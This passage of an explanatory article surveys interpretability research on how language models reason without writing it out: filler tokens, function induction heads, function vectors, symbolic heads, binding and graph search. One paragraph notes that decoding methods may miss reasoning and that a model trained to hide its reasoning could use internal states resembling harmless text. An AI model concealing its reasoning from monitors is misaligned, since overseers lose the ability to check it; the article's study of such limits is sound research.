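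Models can also write the filler themselves. Brauer and colleagues tested Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in writing. They told it not to reason in words and showed it examples with filler. It wrote filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, writing 25 dots raised its accuracy on equations from 29% to 39%, and counting to 25 raised it to 46%.

### From question to filler to answer

The researchers measured attention in DeepSeek V3 to see how information reaches the answer. Most of the attention from the answer position goes to the instructions and worked examples, with or without filler. Without filler, the question's share peaks at 15.8% at layer 40. With filler, its share at that layer falls to 3–4%, and the filler gets 13% with 10 dots or 18% with 100. The filler positions attend to the question and to earlier filler, so much of the information seems to travel from question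 to filler to answer. Attention weights alone can't show what information the filler passes on, and Brauer and colleagues have not identified the attention heads responsible.

They used the logit lens to look for intermediate values at the filler positions. When DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers, the first number was most visible in the first few filler positions and the second appeared later. Their sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer position. The pattern was similar in Kimi K2 and with longer filler. The three values were clearest at the same layers and positions with the Jacobian lens as with the logit lens.

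When an addition failed, both atomic numbers were still visible but their sum was not. The missing sum is unsurprising, since the model was about to give a different answer, but the presence of both numbers suggests that the model had usually recalled the facts and then failed to add them. Similarly, Llama-3.1-8B often added months correctly and then failed to turn the total into a month.

In the equations task, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers with 25 filler dots as without them, with earlier steps in earlier layers. The values all appeared at the answer position without filler, but were spread across the dots with it. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value instead appeared just before the model wrote it. This supports the view that filler adds room for parallel work without adding depth. However, the comparison comes from averaged diagrams for one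 task, and Brauer and colleagues do not claim that it establishes two different algorithms.

### Transplanting the filler

At each layer, a position's key helps determine how much weight attention heads at later positions give it, and its value is the information they receive. The model stores both in the key-value cache. Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model uses what is stored at the filler positions. They did this with a form of activation patching, replacing that part of the cache with the corresponding part from another question.

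Suppose the model has to add 93 to Mozart's age at death, 35, which gives 128. The researchers could replace its filler cache with the one from a run that adds 93 to the atomic number of silicon, 14. If the model uses the fact stored in the filler, its answer should shift towards 107.

In 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's possible next tokens. It became the model's answer in only 13% of cases, or 22% when the model had initially answered the other question correctly and the original one incorrectly. Full swaps were uncommon, probably because the original question was still in the prompt and the model could attend to it directly from the answer position.

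For systems of equations, the other question's answer rose from 236th to 15th place. The transplant changed the model's answer in 35% of 409 pairs, but to the other question's answer in only 6%. Most of the changes therefore spoiled the calculation, which almost any disturbance might do. The other answer's large rise in rank is better evidence that the filler carries information about the calculation.

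In a finer test, the researchers checked whether the positions found with the logit lens were the ones that mattered. They paired questions that had the same second atomic number but different first ones. Prompts with 50 dots had 53 filler positions, and the first number was visible at 12 of them in more than 15% of examples.

| Positions transplanted | Rise in rank of the other answer | Full swaps |
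|---|---|---|
| All 53 | 70 places | 7.4% |
| The 12 where the number was visible | 65 places | 4.4% |
| The other 41 | 12 places | 0% |

The 12 positions produced almost all of the effect, although they made up less than a quarter of the filler. Results for the second number were similar but weaker. The logit lens can show values that a model never uses, but this test largely rules that out for the two atomic numbers. But the low rate of full swaps means the filler is only one influence on the answer.

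### Reading values without knowing them

In these experiments, the researchers knew which intermediate values to look for, but they also built a method that works without that knowledge. The method applies the logit lens to the second half of the network at every filler position, then subtracts each token's average probability over many questions, which removes tokens that always appear. It adds up the remaining scores and gives the 50 highest-scoring tokens to another model, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. This judge has to work out which number or concept the first model was using, without seeing the question or the answer.

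With Sonnet as judge, the method recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases, depending on the task and model. These figures include only questions the models answered correctly, and a case counted as a success if either of the judge's first two guesses was right. For questions that required adding two facts, the judge had to name both numbers. Without a judge, the right values were among the top two suitable tokens in 35% to 85% of cases. Giving the judge the list from a different question reduced its accuracy to almost zero, so it was not guessing from the type of task.

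The judge's own knowledge inflates some results. On two-fact addition in DeepSeek V3, Sonnet named both atomic numbers in 82% of cases. When the researchers replaced those numbers in the list with random ones, it still named both in 39%. It could do this because the lists also contained element names, and a judge given "boron" can supply 5. But the question already mentions boron, so finding the word in the filler doesn't show that the model had looked up its atomic number. The equations task avoids this problem because its variable names are meaningless. There the method found the middle value, such as 79, in about 82% of cases with or without a judge.

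All four tasks break down into steps whose results are numbers or names. This suits the logit lens, which can only output tokens, and researchers can check each reading against a known value. A goal, a plan or a comparison of several possibilities may have no single word that represents it. The lens also misses computation in attention patterns or in directions unrelated to the vocabulary. No one had trained these models to hide their reasoning, and a model trained to do so might use internal states that look like harmless text. Because the method requires full access to a model's internal activity, outside researchers can't use it on GPT-6 Astra, whose chains without written reasoning are among the longest measured so far.

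## A rule made up in the prompt

A two-step question about Dallas or an airport in Belgrade includes both steps, but a prompt can also leave one step for the model to infer from examples. Given "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", a model can continue with 6, the correct sum, or with 7, which fits the examples. To get 7, it has to add as usual and then add one more. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) studied this task, which they call off-by-one addition, in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*.

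They tested six open models on 100 questions with numbers below 1,000, giving up to 32 examples before each question. The models were Meta's Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, Google's Gemma-2 9B, Microsoft's Phi-4 14B, Mistral-v0.1 7B and Qwen-2.5 7B. None of the examples had the same answer as the question, so the models couldn't succeed by copying. All six did better with more examples, and Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were almost always right with eight. In conference slides, Ye, Ren and Jia (2026) show Llama-3 8B answering 5 to "2+2=" after the single example "1+1=3".

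To find the mechanism, Ye and colleagues mainly studied Gemma-2 9B on single-digit numbers. The model was right 33% of the time with four examples and 86% with sixteen. To save computing power, they traced the circuit with four examples, even though the model usually failed in that setting. They then tested the circuit with sixteen.

### Induction heads

The circuit resembles a simpler mechanism, the induction head, which completes repeated sequences. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". In one layer, a previous-token head copies information about the first "Aunt" into the vector at "Sally", which then also represents "comes after Aunt". In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Aunt" attends to the position with that information and raises the score of "Sally". The mechanism needs two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for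 In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, "Sally" and the second "Aunt" share no information at the start.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that induction heads play a major role whenever a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) describe a second type of induction head, which copies whole words instead of single tokens and helps with word-by-word translation. But copying cannot explain off-by-one addition, because the answer 7 appears nowhere in the prompt.

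### Path patching

In ordinary activation patching, a change to one component spreads through all the later layers. Path patching restricts the change to one route, so researchers can tell which component a head affects directly. For each head, Ye and colleagues did the following:

1. They ran the model on an ordinary prompt (1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=) and an off-by-one prompt (1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=) and saved its activity.
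2. They ran the off-by-one prompt again with the head's output from the ordinary run, and recorded how this changed one chosen target, such as a later head or the final scores.
3. They ran the off-by-one prompt once more, changing only the target.

If the answer moves from 7 back towards 6, the head contributes to the extra one through that target. To measure this, let D be the score of 6 minus the score of 7:

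effect = (D after patching − D off-by-one) / (D off-by-one − D ordinary)

Suppose D is 7 on the ordinary prompt and −1 on the off-by-one prompt, and a patch raises the −1 to 1. The effect is 2 / −8, or −25%, so the patch moved the model a quarter of the way back to ordinary addition.

Ye and colleagues worked backwards from the answer. They first measured each head's effect on the final scores, and ten of the model's 672 heads had an effect of more than 2%. Four of these are in the last two layers. The other six attend from the final "=" to the answers in the examples, and the strongest of them had an effect of −27% by itself. The researchers then measured effects on these six heads and found eight more heads that matter. These eight attend from each example's answer to the "=" just before it.

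### From 6 to 7

Ye and colleagues propose that the early layers have calculated 2 as the expected next token by the "=" in "1+1=", but the next token is 3. At the 3, the eight previous-token heads bring in information from the "=", so this position now represents a gap of one between the expected and actual answers. The same happens at the 5 in "2+2=5", where the model expected 4. At the final "=", the early layers calculate 6. The six heads, which the researchers call function induction heads, attend to the 3 and the 5 and bring over the "+1" operation, where an ordinary induction head would bring over a token. This shifts the answer from 6 to 7.

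The evidence is strongest for the function induction heads. Replacing the outputs of all six with those from ordinary addition reduced accuracy on off-by-one addition from 86% to zero, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads made little difference. The logit lens supports the proposed order of the steps, because the scores for the two prompts diverge clearly only after layer 25 of 42.

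The researchers added each head's output to a prompt that only requires copying, such as "2=2, 3=". Each head supplied only part of the "+1" needed to change the answer from 3 to 4. One raised the score of 4, and another raised the scores of all digits above 3. A third lowered the score of 3, and a fourth lowered the score of 2. Together, the six heads and three weaker ones shifted the model towards 4, and they had the same "+1" effect for other starting digits.

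The other parts of the proposal are less certain. Removing the previous-token heads almost completely restored ordinary addition, so these heads matter, but nobody has directly read a "gap of one" from their output. When the researchers added that output to the copying prompt, it favoured the next number, as expected, but also the previous one. The four heads in the last two layers are harder to explain. Ye and colleagues suggest that these heads weigh 6 against 7, but their combined effect favours 6.

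The circuit's faithfulness was 78.4%. It recovered most of the shift from ordinary addition but still scored 6 slightly above 7. On the off-by-one prompts, the full model scored the right answer 1.26 above the ordinary sum on average, while the circuit alone scored it 0.56 below. Adding six more heads raised faithfulness to 89%, just enough to put 7 ahead.

Ye and colleagues found the same three groups of heads in Llama-3 8B, Llama-2 7B and Mistral, although the last group was less clear in Mistral. In Llama-2, the function induction heads supplied something closer to "+2" than "+1", which may be why it was right only 6% of the time on single-digit numbers.

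### Other tasks that use the same heads

If these heads carry operations in general, they should also help with other made-up rules. The researchers tested Gemma-2 9B on four: adding two to every sum, moving the answer to a multiple-choice question one letter along (so B becomes C), shifting letters of the alphabet by two places, and adding in base 8. Replacing the six heads' outputs with those from the unaltered task sharply lowered accuracy on all four, and the model mostly went back to the unaltered task. On the two tasks with letters, it still followed the new rule 12% and 36% of the time. Replacing the three weaker heads as well reduced both figures to about zero, so those heads may matter more for letters than for numbers.

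This is good evidence that the model reuses one mechanism for different first steps, since answering an exam question has little in common with adding. But the second step was always some kind of shift, and the model could do only a few shifts. In the alphabet task, it did reasonably well only with shifts of up to two places backwards or three forwards, and with a shift of 13. The shift of 13 is probably familiar from training text, because ROT13 is a common cipher online.

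Base 8 is harder because the rule has a condition. For the sums the researchers used, a model can get the right answer by adding as usual and then adding 2, but only if the last digits add up to 8 or more. They tested 100 prompts of each kind, with 32 examples in each prompt:

| Last digits add up to | Example | Ordinary sum | Base-8 sum | Model gave the ordinary sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or less | 60 + 16 | 76 | 76 | 93% |
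| 8 or 9 | 13 + 35 | 48 | 50 | 68% |
| 10 or more | 25 + 16 | 41 | 43 | 83% |

The ordinary sum is correct only in the first row. In the second row, the model changed both digits as required in just 16% of cases. In another 16% it changed only the first digit, which would turn 48 into 58. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model can infer "+2" to some extent but has trouble inferring when to apply it. Overall accuracy would not show this, because a model that ignores the rule still gets every sum in the first row right.

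### Tasks stored as vectors

The idea that attention heads can carry a task comes from Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They gave models lists of examples, such as words paired with their opposites, and averaged each head's output at the last token over many such lists. To find the heads that matter, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that no rule was left. They then inserted one head's average at a time and measured how much the right answer's probability rose. In GPT-J, they added up the averages of the ten best heads:

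v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + ā₁₀

The result, v, is the task's function vector. When Todd and colleagues added it to a middle layer while GPT-J read a single word with no examples, average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama 2 70B it rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions the models could answer when given ten examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. Adding the vector to late layers had little effect, which suggests that it triggers computation in the layers that follow instead of containing the answer.

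Function induction heads fit this description, but they are not the same heads as the function vector heads. In Llama-2 7B, the ten strongest function vector heads are all before layer 20, while the function induction heads are in layers 29 to 31. Ye and colleagues suggest that the later heads are a variant that models use when the rule applies to the result of an earlier step.

A function vector can be hard to read. Todd and colleagues applied the unembedding to the vector for translating into French and got nonsense tokens. The vector for opposites gave words such as "lesser" and "negate", but a vector rebuilt from the top 100 tokens produced the right answer only 5% of the time, compared with 48% for the original. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports similar gaps across several models and tasks. A lens that shows intermediate values such as "spider" may therefore miss the rule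 the model is applying to them.

### Adding two tasks together

If tasks are vectors, adding them might produce new tasks. Todd and colleagues tested this on lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted vectors for copying the first item, copying the last item and naming the first item's capital, then combined them:

last item's capital = copy last + first item's capital − copy first

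The subtraction should remove "first" and leave "capital", so the model should answer Paris. The table shows GPT-J's accuracy with this combined vector, with a vector extracted from examples of the full task, and with ten examples in the prompt:

| Task for the last item | Combined vector | Extracted vector | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital | 60% | 15% | 32% |
| Capitalize the word | 76% | 64% | 91% |
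| Give the past tense | 29% | 18% | 89% |
| Give the opposite | 7% | 2% | 25% |
| Translate into French | 6% | 16% | 45% |

The combined vector for capitals did better than showing the model ten examples, so adding vectors can work, but it mostly failed for opposites and French. Even the successful combinations only choose an item and apply one operation to it, and Todd and colleagues suspect that this works because separate mechanisms handle the two steps. Two operations in sequence would be a harder test, because the sum of two vectors is the same in either order. A sum of "double" and "add one" could not by itself indicate which comes first.

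Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, found a limit on what one vector can do. They studied task vectors, a related kind of vector taken from the whole residual stream at one position instead of from the outputs of selected heads. They propose that a task vector acts like one example that blends all those in the prompt. In a simplified transformer, a single example can only produce outputs along one line. A task that turns x into y and y into x needs both outputs to lie on that line, and the transformer can do it only if y equals x or −x.

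The prediction held in Llama-7B. With a task vector, the model changed lowercase letters to uppercase 91% of the time and uppercase to lowercase 99% of the time. When the task was to switch whichever case it was given, accuracy with a task vector fell to 55%, compared with 100% when the prompt contained ten examples. The model usually produced the right letter, but the case was wrong about half the time. Inserting several vectors into a prompt with examples helped only slightly.

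Other results also suggest that adding vectors works within limits. *As X, Do Y* (2026) reports that a persona and a task combine approximately by addition, but only up to a point. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports extracting function vectors from newer models, but adding one to a prompt without examples did not get Gemma 3 models to perform the task.

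### What the circuit leaves out

The comparison that isolates the "+1" misses the components that calculate the ordinary sum, 6. Both prompts end in "3+3=", so those components do much the same thing in both runs, and swapping their outputs changes little. Ye and colleagues also limited the circuit to attention heads, although their earlier patching showed that MLPs matter at some positions. As in ordinary addition, MLPs may do the calculation, applying the "+1" once the heads have supplied it.

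The circuit also doesn't explain how a model chooses among rules that fit the examples. "1+1=3" and "2+2=5" fit "add one to the sum", but they also fit "raise 2 to the power of the first number and add one", which gives 9 for 3+3 instead of 7. More varied examples exclude that second rule, but "25+16=42" still fits both off-by-one addition and ordinary addition in base 9.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, provide some evidence on this choice. Working mainly with Gemma-2-2b, they found that a prompt's function vector is close to a weighted sum of vectors for its individual examples. They then mixed examples that fit two rules with examples that fit only one. For instance, "put → put" fits both copying and the past tense, while "go → went" fits only the past tense. In one test, three of the ten examples fit only one rule. These three received 61% of the attention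 that function vector heads gave to the examples in the intact model, and 32% when the researchers blocked the examples from exchanging information.

A model can therefore give more weight to the examples that determine which rule applies, and it does so partly by comparing examples with one another. This explains which examples get more weight, but not how the model arrives at the candidate rules. Wang and colleagues tested only simple one-step tasks and left combined tasks to future work.

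Ye and colleagues also trained small three-layer transformers from scratch, and these did not learn to choose between rules based on the examples in the prompt. In one group's training data, half the prompts used ordinary addition and half used sums that were two too high, each with five examples showing which rule applied. The models got only 16% of the ordinary sums and 11% of the plus-two sums right. They scored 76% on off-by-one addition, which they had never seen, apparently because they had learned to answer halfway between the two rules regardless of the examples.

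## Abstract patterns and new pairings

Off-by-one addition applies a new rule to familiar numbers. A prompt can also apply a rule to unrelated fragments of text, such as "iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe". Each group follows the pattern ABA, in which the third item repeats the first, so the next item should be "ks". If the pattern were ABB, the answer would be "ixe". The fragments are chosen at random, so associations between them can't help predict the answer.

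A programmer would handle an abstract pattern with variables, which are names such as A and B that can stand for any value. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models have learned to do something similar. Psychologists have long used such patterns, including in a 1999 study of seven-month-old infants, to argue that human thought relies on symbols.

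### From words to roles and back

Yang and colleagues mainly studied Llama-3.1 70B, which solved 95% of these problems after two examples. They propose that three groups of attention heads do the work in sequence:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads at the third word of each example attend to the earlier copy of the same word. They bring over the copy's place in the example instead of the word itself. The second "iac" now carries the information that it repeats the first word, which gives it the role A.
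2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads at the end of the prompt attend to the third words of the examples and predict that the role A comes next.
3. In late layers, retrieval heads find the word that fills this role in the unfinished group, and raise the score of "ks".

An ordinary induction head could not do this, because "ixe" has not appeared earlier in the text.

To test the proposal, the researchers had to separate a word's role from the word itself. They wrote pairs of prompts like these, with two examples in each:

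| Rule | One of the examples | Unfinished group | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac ilege iac | ks ixe | ks |
| ABB | ilege iac iac | ixe ks | ks |

The third word of the example is "iac" in both prompts, but it has role A in one and role B in the other. If the researchers copy only the role from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt, the model's answer should shift towards "ixe", which is the right answer to neither prompt. Patching had this effect in early layers, mostly at the third word of each example, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. In a second comparison, the rule stayed the same and the words in the unfinished group swapped places. This time, patching took effect in later layers, as expected if retrieval heads supply the word.

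Ablation gave similar results. When the researchers removed the most important heads of any one type, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed unimportant heads instead, it reached zero only after almost every head was gone.

They repeated the patching on 12 more models. The nine models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families performed almost perfectly when given ten examples, and all had the three groups of heads in the expected order. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and had no clear symbol abstraction heads. The same three stages appeared in letter puzzles and in analogies based on opposites or synonyms. However, heads that mattered for one kind of word analogy often did not matter for the other, so the models seem to use the same strategy across tasks, but not always the same components.

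In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) found that the last two stages can work even when the prompt contains no examples. Given only two words, Gemma 2-2B followed the ABA rule 1% of the time. The rate rose to 56% when Wessel inserted the outputs that 16 of the model's 208 heads had produced on a prompt with ten ABA examples. Outputs from ABB examples made the model repeat the second word instead. The examples therefore seem to supply information to heads that can already use it.

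### How abstract the roles are

Yang and colleagues name two properties of symbol processing: a variable should have the same representation whatever its value, and it should point to a value stored elsewhere. The evidence for the second property is good, since the model finds the role first and the word later. The first property holds only partly, because the outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads also varied with the words in the prompt. A decoder trained on one set of words could still identify the rule from prompts with entirely different words more than 98% of the time, so part of the output is independent of the words. But this doesn't show that later layers use only that part.

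Wessel tested what later layers use by inserting the outputs of symbolic induction heads from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with one. If the heads carry only a role, the effect should be the same whether or not the two prompts share any words. This held in Llama 3.1-8B, where accuracy on ABA rose from 60% to 83% in both cases. Outputs from prompts with different words gave only about two-thirds of the benefit in Gemma 2-2B and about half in Qwen 3-4B. How closely a role resembles a true variable therefore depends on the model.

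The representations may also depend on the format of the prompt. Yang and colleagues found that symbolic induction heads are mostly the same heads that produce function vectors (r = 0.86). Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for seven relations, such as opposites, from prompts in different formats. For the same relation, the vector from open-ended questions was nearly at right angles to the one from multiple-choice questions. They also added vectors for opposites to a prompt ending in "salty". The vector from open-ended English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, while the vector from multiple-choice examples raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

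Other heads represented each relation in a similar way across formats, but they had less influence on the answer. In Llama 3.1 70B, the top 20 heads for consistency across formats and the top 20 for influence on the answer did not overlap. Opiełka and colleagues did not test ABA patterns, so this is indirect evidence about them, but it suggests that the heads with the most effect on answers are not the most abstract ones.

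A network can also learn the task without all three stages. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. The transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but neither of the other two types. Instead, they held the two words of the unfinished group in separate directions of the residual stream, then rotated these directions according to the rule so that the right word ended up where the output step could read it.

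Li and Webb also swapped roles by subtracting the average activity for one rule at the third word and adding the average for the other. In the best cases, the transformers then always gave the answer for the opposite rule, and so did an MLP-only network, which has no attention. A successful role swap is therefore good evidence that a network uses a role that doesn't depend on particular words, but it can't show which algorithm applies that role.

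The variety of the training data mattered more than the type of network. In one experiment, every word appeared in only one role during training. The transformers still solved new problems of the same kind almost perfectly, but swapping roles had almost no effect, apparently because they had learned which words go with which role. With a vocabulary of only 100 words, such a model failed when the test reversed the roles. Without that test, its accuracy would have looked like evidence of an abstract rule.

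Researchers disagree about what to call this behavior. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes language models as sophisticated pattern completers and predicts that they will consistently fail on new formats. Their success with arbitrary words counts against a strong version of that view, although a list of repeated patterns is a familiar format. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), Griffiths, Lake and colleagues take a middle position: symbols describe the problem a network has to solve, and the network approximates the solution by other means. They add that there is no settled account of when one system implements another. Yang and colleagues likewise wrote, in the first version of their paper, that the model probably carries out an approximate version of the three stages, and this description fits the later evidence best.

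### Interchange interventions

Retrieval heads can find "ks" only if the model has kept track of which word fills the role A. Keeping track of which items belong together is called binding, and researchers usually study it with prompts that pair people with things. Take this one:

"Pete loves jam. Ann loves pie. What does Ann love?"

A model could reach the correct answer, "pie", either by finding the food that goes with the name Ann or by finding that Ann is in the second sentence and looking up the second food.

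An interchange intervention can distinguish between the two methods. It is activation patching with a prediction made in advance. Researchers first state a hypothesised variable, such as the place of Ann's sentence, and say which part of the network carries it, such as the vector at the last token in a certain layer. They then choose a second prompt in which the variable has a different value:

"Ann loves tea. Pete loves ale. What does Ann love?"

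Finally, they run the first prompt again with that vector replaced by its counterpart from the second prompt. The new answer depends on what the vector carries:

| Content of the vector | Value in the second prompt | Answer to the first prompt after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The place of Ann's sentence | First | Jam |
| The name in the question | Ann | Pie |
| The answer | Tea | Tea |

If the model now outputs "jam", that strongly supports the hypothesis about place. "Jam" isn't the right answer to either prompt, and a general disturbance would be unlikely to produce it consistently.

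Causal abstraction extends this test to a whole algorithm. Researchers write the algorithm as a small causal model, match each of its variables to a part of the network, and make the same swaps in both. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the two give the same output. The mapping has to be simple, because a flexible enough one can make any algorithm appear to fit.

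### Looking back for the answer

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer and then Carla fills another with coffee. The model must say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that person could not know.

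One proposal is that the model labels each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) traces the general idea to Feng and Steinhardt, who suggested in 2023 that models give the same internal tag to items that belong together.

In the story, the labels for Carla and her container reach the position of the word "coffee". There they serve as an address, stored next to a payload, which is content the model may need later. When the question mentions Carla and her container, copies of these labels reach the end of the prompt and serve as a pointer. Attention heads match the pointer to the address and bring the payload to the end of the prompt. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback.

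The first lookback retrieves only the drink's label, "second". Another lookback then uses this label to fetch the word "coffee". Storing addresses is useful because a model processing a story has no information about which question will follow.

To test the second lookback, the researchers used another story with different drinks and with the people and containers in reverse order. Its correct answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They copied the vector at the last token of this story into the original one. In Llama-3-70B, copying it after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 consistently gave "beer", the first drink in the original story. The vector therefore carries the drink's position in the order of mention in the middle layers, and the drink itself only later.

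This is strong evidence for a pointer, but the 80 cases included only questions the model had answered correctly, and every story had two characters. When the story said that one character could see what the other was doing, the model seemed to use a further lookback to add the observed character's knowledge. Because the stories had only two characters, the researchers could not determine exactly what information this lookback retrieved.

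### Three ways to find an item

A story with two characters has only a first and a last position. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested lists of 3 to 20 groups and found that models combine three ways of retrieving an item. The positional mechanism uses the group's place in the list. The lexical mechanism uses an associated word, for example finding what Ann loves by looking for the group that contains "Ann". The reflexive mechanism uses a direct pointer to the answer's own position.

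A direct pointer is useful because attention heads can read only earlier text. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" can't contain information about "tea", which comes later, so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name labeled "tea". Instead, the position of "tea" can store a pointer back to "Tim".

In ordinary prompts, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts in which they disagree, along these lines:

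- First prompt: "Ann loves ale. Joe loves jam. Pete loves pie. Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
- Second prompt: "Joe loves ale. Ann loves pie. Pete loves jam. Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

They copied the vector at the last token from the second prompt into the first, just before the layer at which the model retrieves the answer:

| Mechanism | Information from the second prompt | Answer to the first prompt |
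|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | Jam |
| Lexical | The name Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | Pie |

The last row may be flawed because "pie" is also the second prompt's answer, so the vector might contain the word itself. To check, the researchers replaced "pie" in the second prompt with "cod", which does not appear in the first. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the vector at the usual layer, but it did when they copied it one layer later. So at the usual layer the vector contains a pointer, which fails if it has nothing to point to.

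### How the mix changes

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks. They tested two of the smaller models on all ten of their tasks, which included questions about musicians and their instruments and about objects in boxes. The pattern was similar across these models and tasks.

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism was strong for the first and last groups but accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2b's answers in the middle. Many of the other answers fitted none of the three mechanisms exactly but came from groups near the indicated position, as if the positional signal were only approximate. Position became less reliable in the middle as the list grew longer.

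The other two mechanisms compensate for this, and how much each contributes depends on which item in a group the question asks for. In groups of three, the model relied mainly on the lexical mechanism to find the last item, mainly on the reflexive one to find the first, and on both to find the middle one.

The researchers then combined the mechanisms in a formula that gives each group i in the list a score:

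score(i) = w × N(i; p, σ) + (a if i = l) + (b if i = r)

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms indicate. N is a bell curve centred on p, so groups near p also get some of the positional score. Its width σ is greatest when p is near the middle of the list. The lexical mechanism adds only to the score of l, and the reflexive mechanism only to the score of r. The researchers fitted σ and the weights w, a and b to Gemma-2-2b's behaviour after swaps, letting a and b vary with the group's position.

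The formula's predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's (1 is a perfect match) on combinations of p, l and r not used in the fitting. A purely positional account that puts all the probability on group p scored 0.44, which is lower than the 0.5 scored by giving every group the same probability.

That comparison exaggerates the benefit of adding two mechanisms, because the positional account's score is lowered by the certainty of its predictions as well as by the missing mechanisms. A bell curve around p, without the other mechanisms, scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item the question asked for. The full formula is still clearly better, but it predicts averages over 150 swaps for each combination, which are easier to predict than single answers. It also takes p, l and r as given, so it describes how the model weighs the three signals but not how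 it computes them.

### Short lists and long texts

Earlier studies that found a clean positional mechanism used lists of two or three groups, which have almost no middle. Their swaps worked because position determines most answers in such short lists, but this doesn't show that the same mechanism is enough for 20 groups. Even perfect interchange intervention accuracy applies only to the kinds of prompts tested, and it can't reveal a second mechanism if both mechanisms predict the same answer on every prompt. Researchers therefore need to vary the length of the list, the position of the answer and the requested item before they treat a mechanism as complete.

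Gur-Arieh and colleagues made their test more like ordinary text by placing filler sentences, such as "this is a known fact", between the groups. With a little filler, the mix of mechanisms stayed much the same. As they added more, the lexical mechanism weakened and the model relied more on position, even though the positional signal was becoming less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, that signal had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest that this could explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

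*Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) examines how the mix of the three mechanisms depends on a model's positional encoding, which is its method of representing token order. It measures the mix as the ratio of answers that follow position to answers that follow the other two mechanisms. Li and Webb (2026) found that the variety of the training data affects binding as well as abstract patterns. When their transformers were trained on data in which each word was always a name or always an attribute, swapping the internal tags changed the answer as expected in 44% of cases, compared with 100% when words could be either.

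Real texts also contain several facts about the same person or object, so a single tag for each group is not enough. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) proposes that models use something like a table, with one index for the entity and another for the relation. To name the country where a brush was designed, for example, a model would combine the indices for the brush and "designed in" and retrieve the contents of that cell, such as "France". A linear readout can recover both indices from the model's activity across several sentences.

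## Searching a graph, silently and in writing

A model can work out which month comes six months after August by following steps in a fixed order, but finding a route through a graph may require trying several possibilities. Computer scientists have well-understood algorithms for this, so researchers can work out in advance what each one should look like inside a model.

### Two textbook algorithms

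Suppose doors lead from a lobby to rooms A and B, from A to C and D, and from B to E and F. The task is to get from the lobby to E. Breadth-first search visits every room one step away before it visits any room two steps away. Depth-first search follows one branch to its end, then goes back and tries the next:

| Algorithm | Order of visits |
|---|---|
| Breadth-first | Lobby, A, B, C, D, E |
| Depth-first | Lobby, A, C, D, B, E |

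If a model performed one step of the search in each layer, B would become prominent before C and D in a breadth-first search and after them in a depth-first search. Both algorithms could also start with B instead of A, so a fair test has to accept every order that each algorithm allows.

Eberle and colleagues ran such a test on Llama-3.1-8B, using a two-step tree of rooms like this one. The model read a description of the connections and had to answer, yes or no, whether a path leads from the lobby to the goal. In 14 of the 32 layers, the last token gave significantly more attention to rooms on the correct path than to rooms on the incorrect one, and in three layers it did the opposite. Attention to the goal peaked in layers 13 and 14, and around layer 19 the last token's attention shifted to the correct response.

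To extract a sequence of steps, the researchers took the two rooms with the most similar vectors in each layer. They compared this sequence with every possible breadth-first and depth-first order, ignoring any gaps between matching steps. On average, only 18% of the steps matched a breadth-first search and 24% a depth-first one. The results for the 70-billion-parameter version were similar. In a later summary, *How do LLMs Solve Multi-step Reasoning?* (2025), they conclude that the model probably doesn't use an accurate map of the rooms, and that it probably shifts towards the correct path instead of searching step by step.

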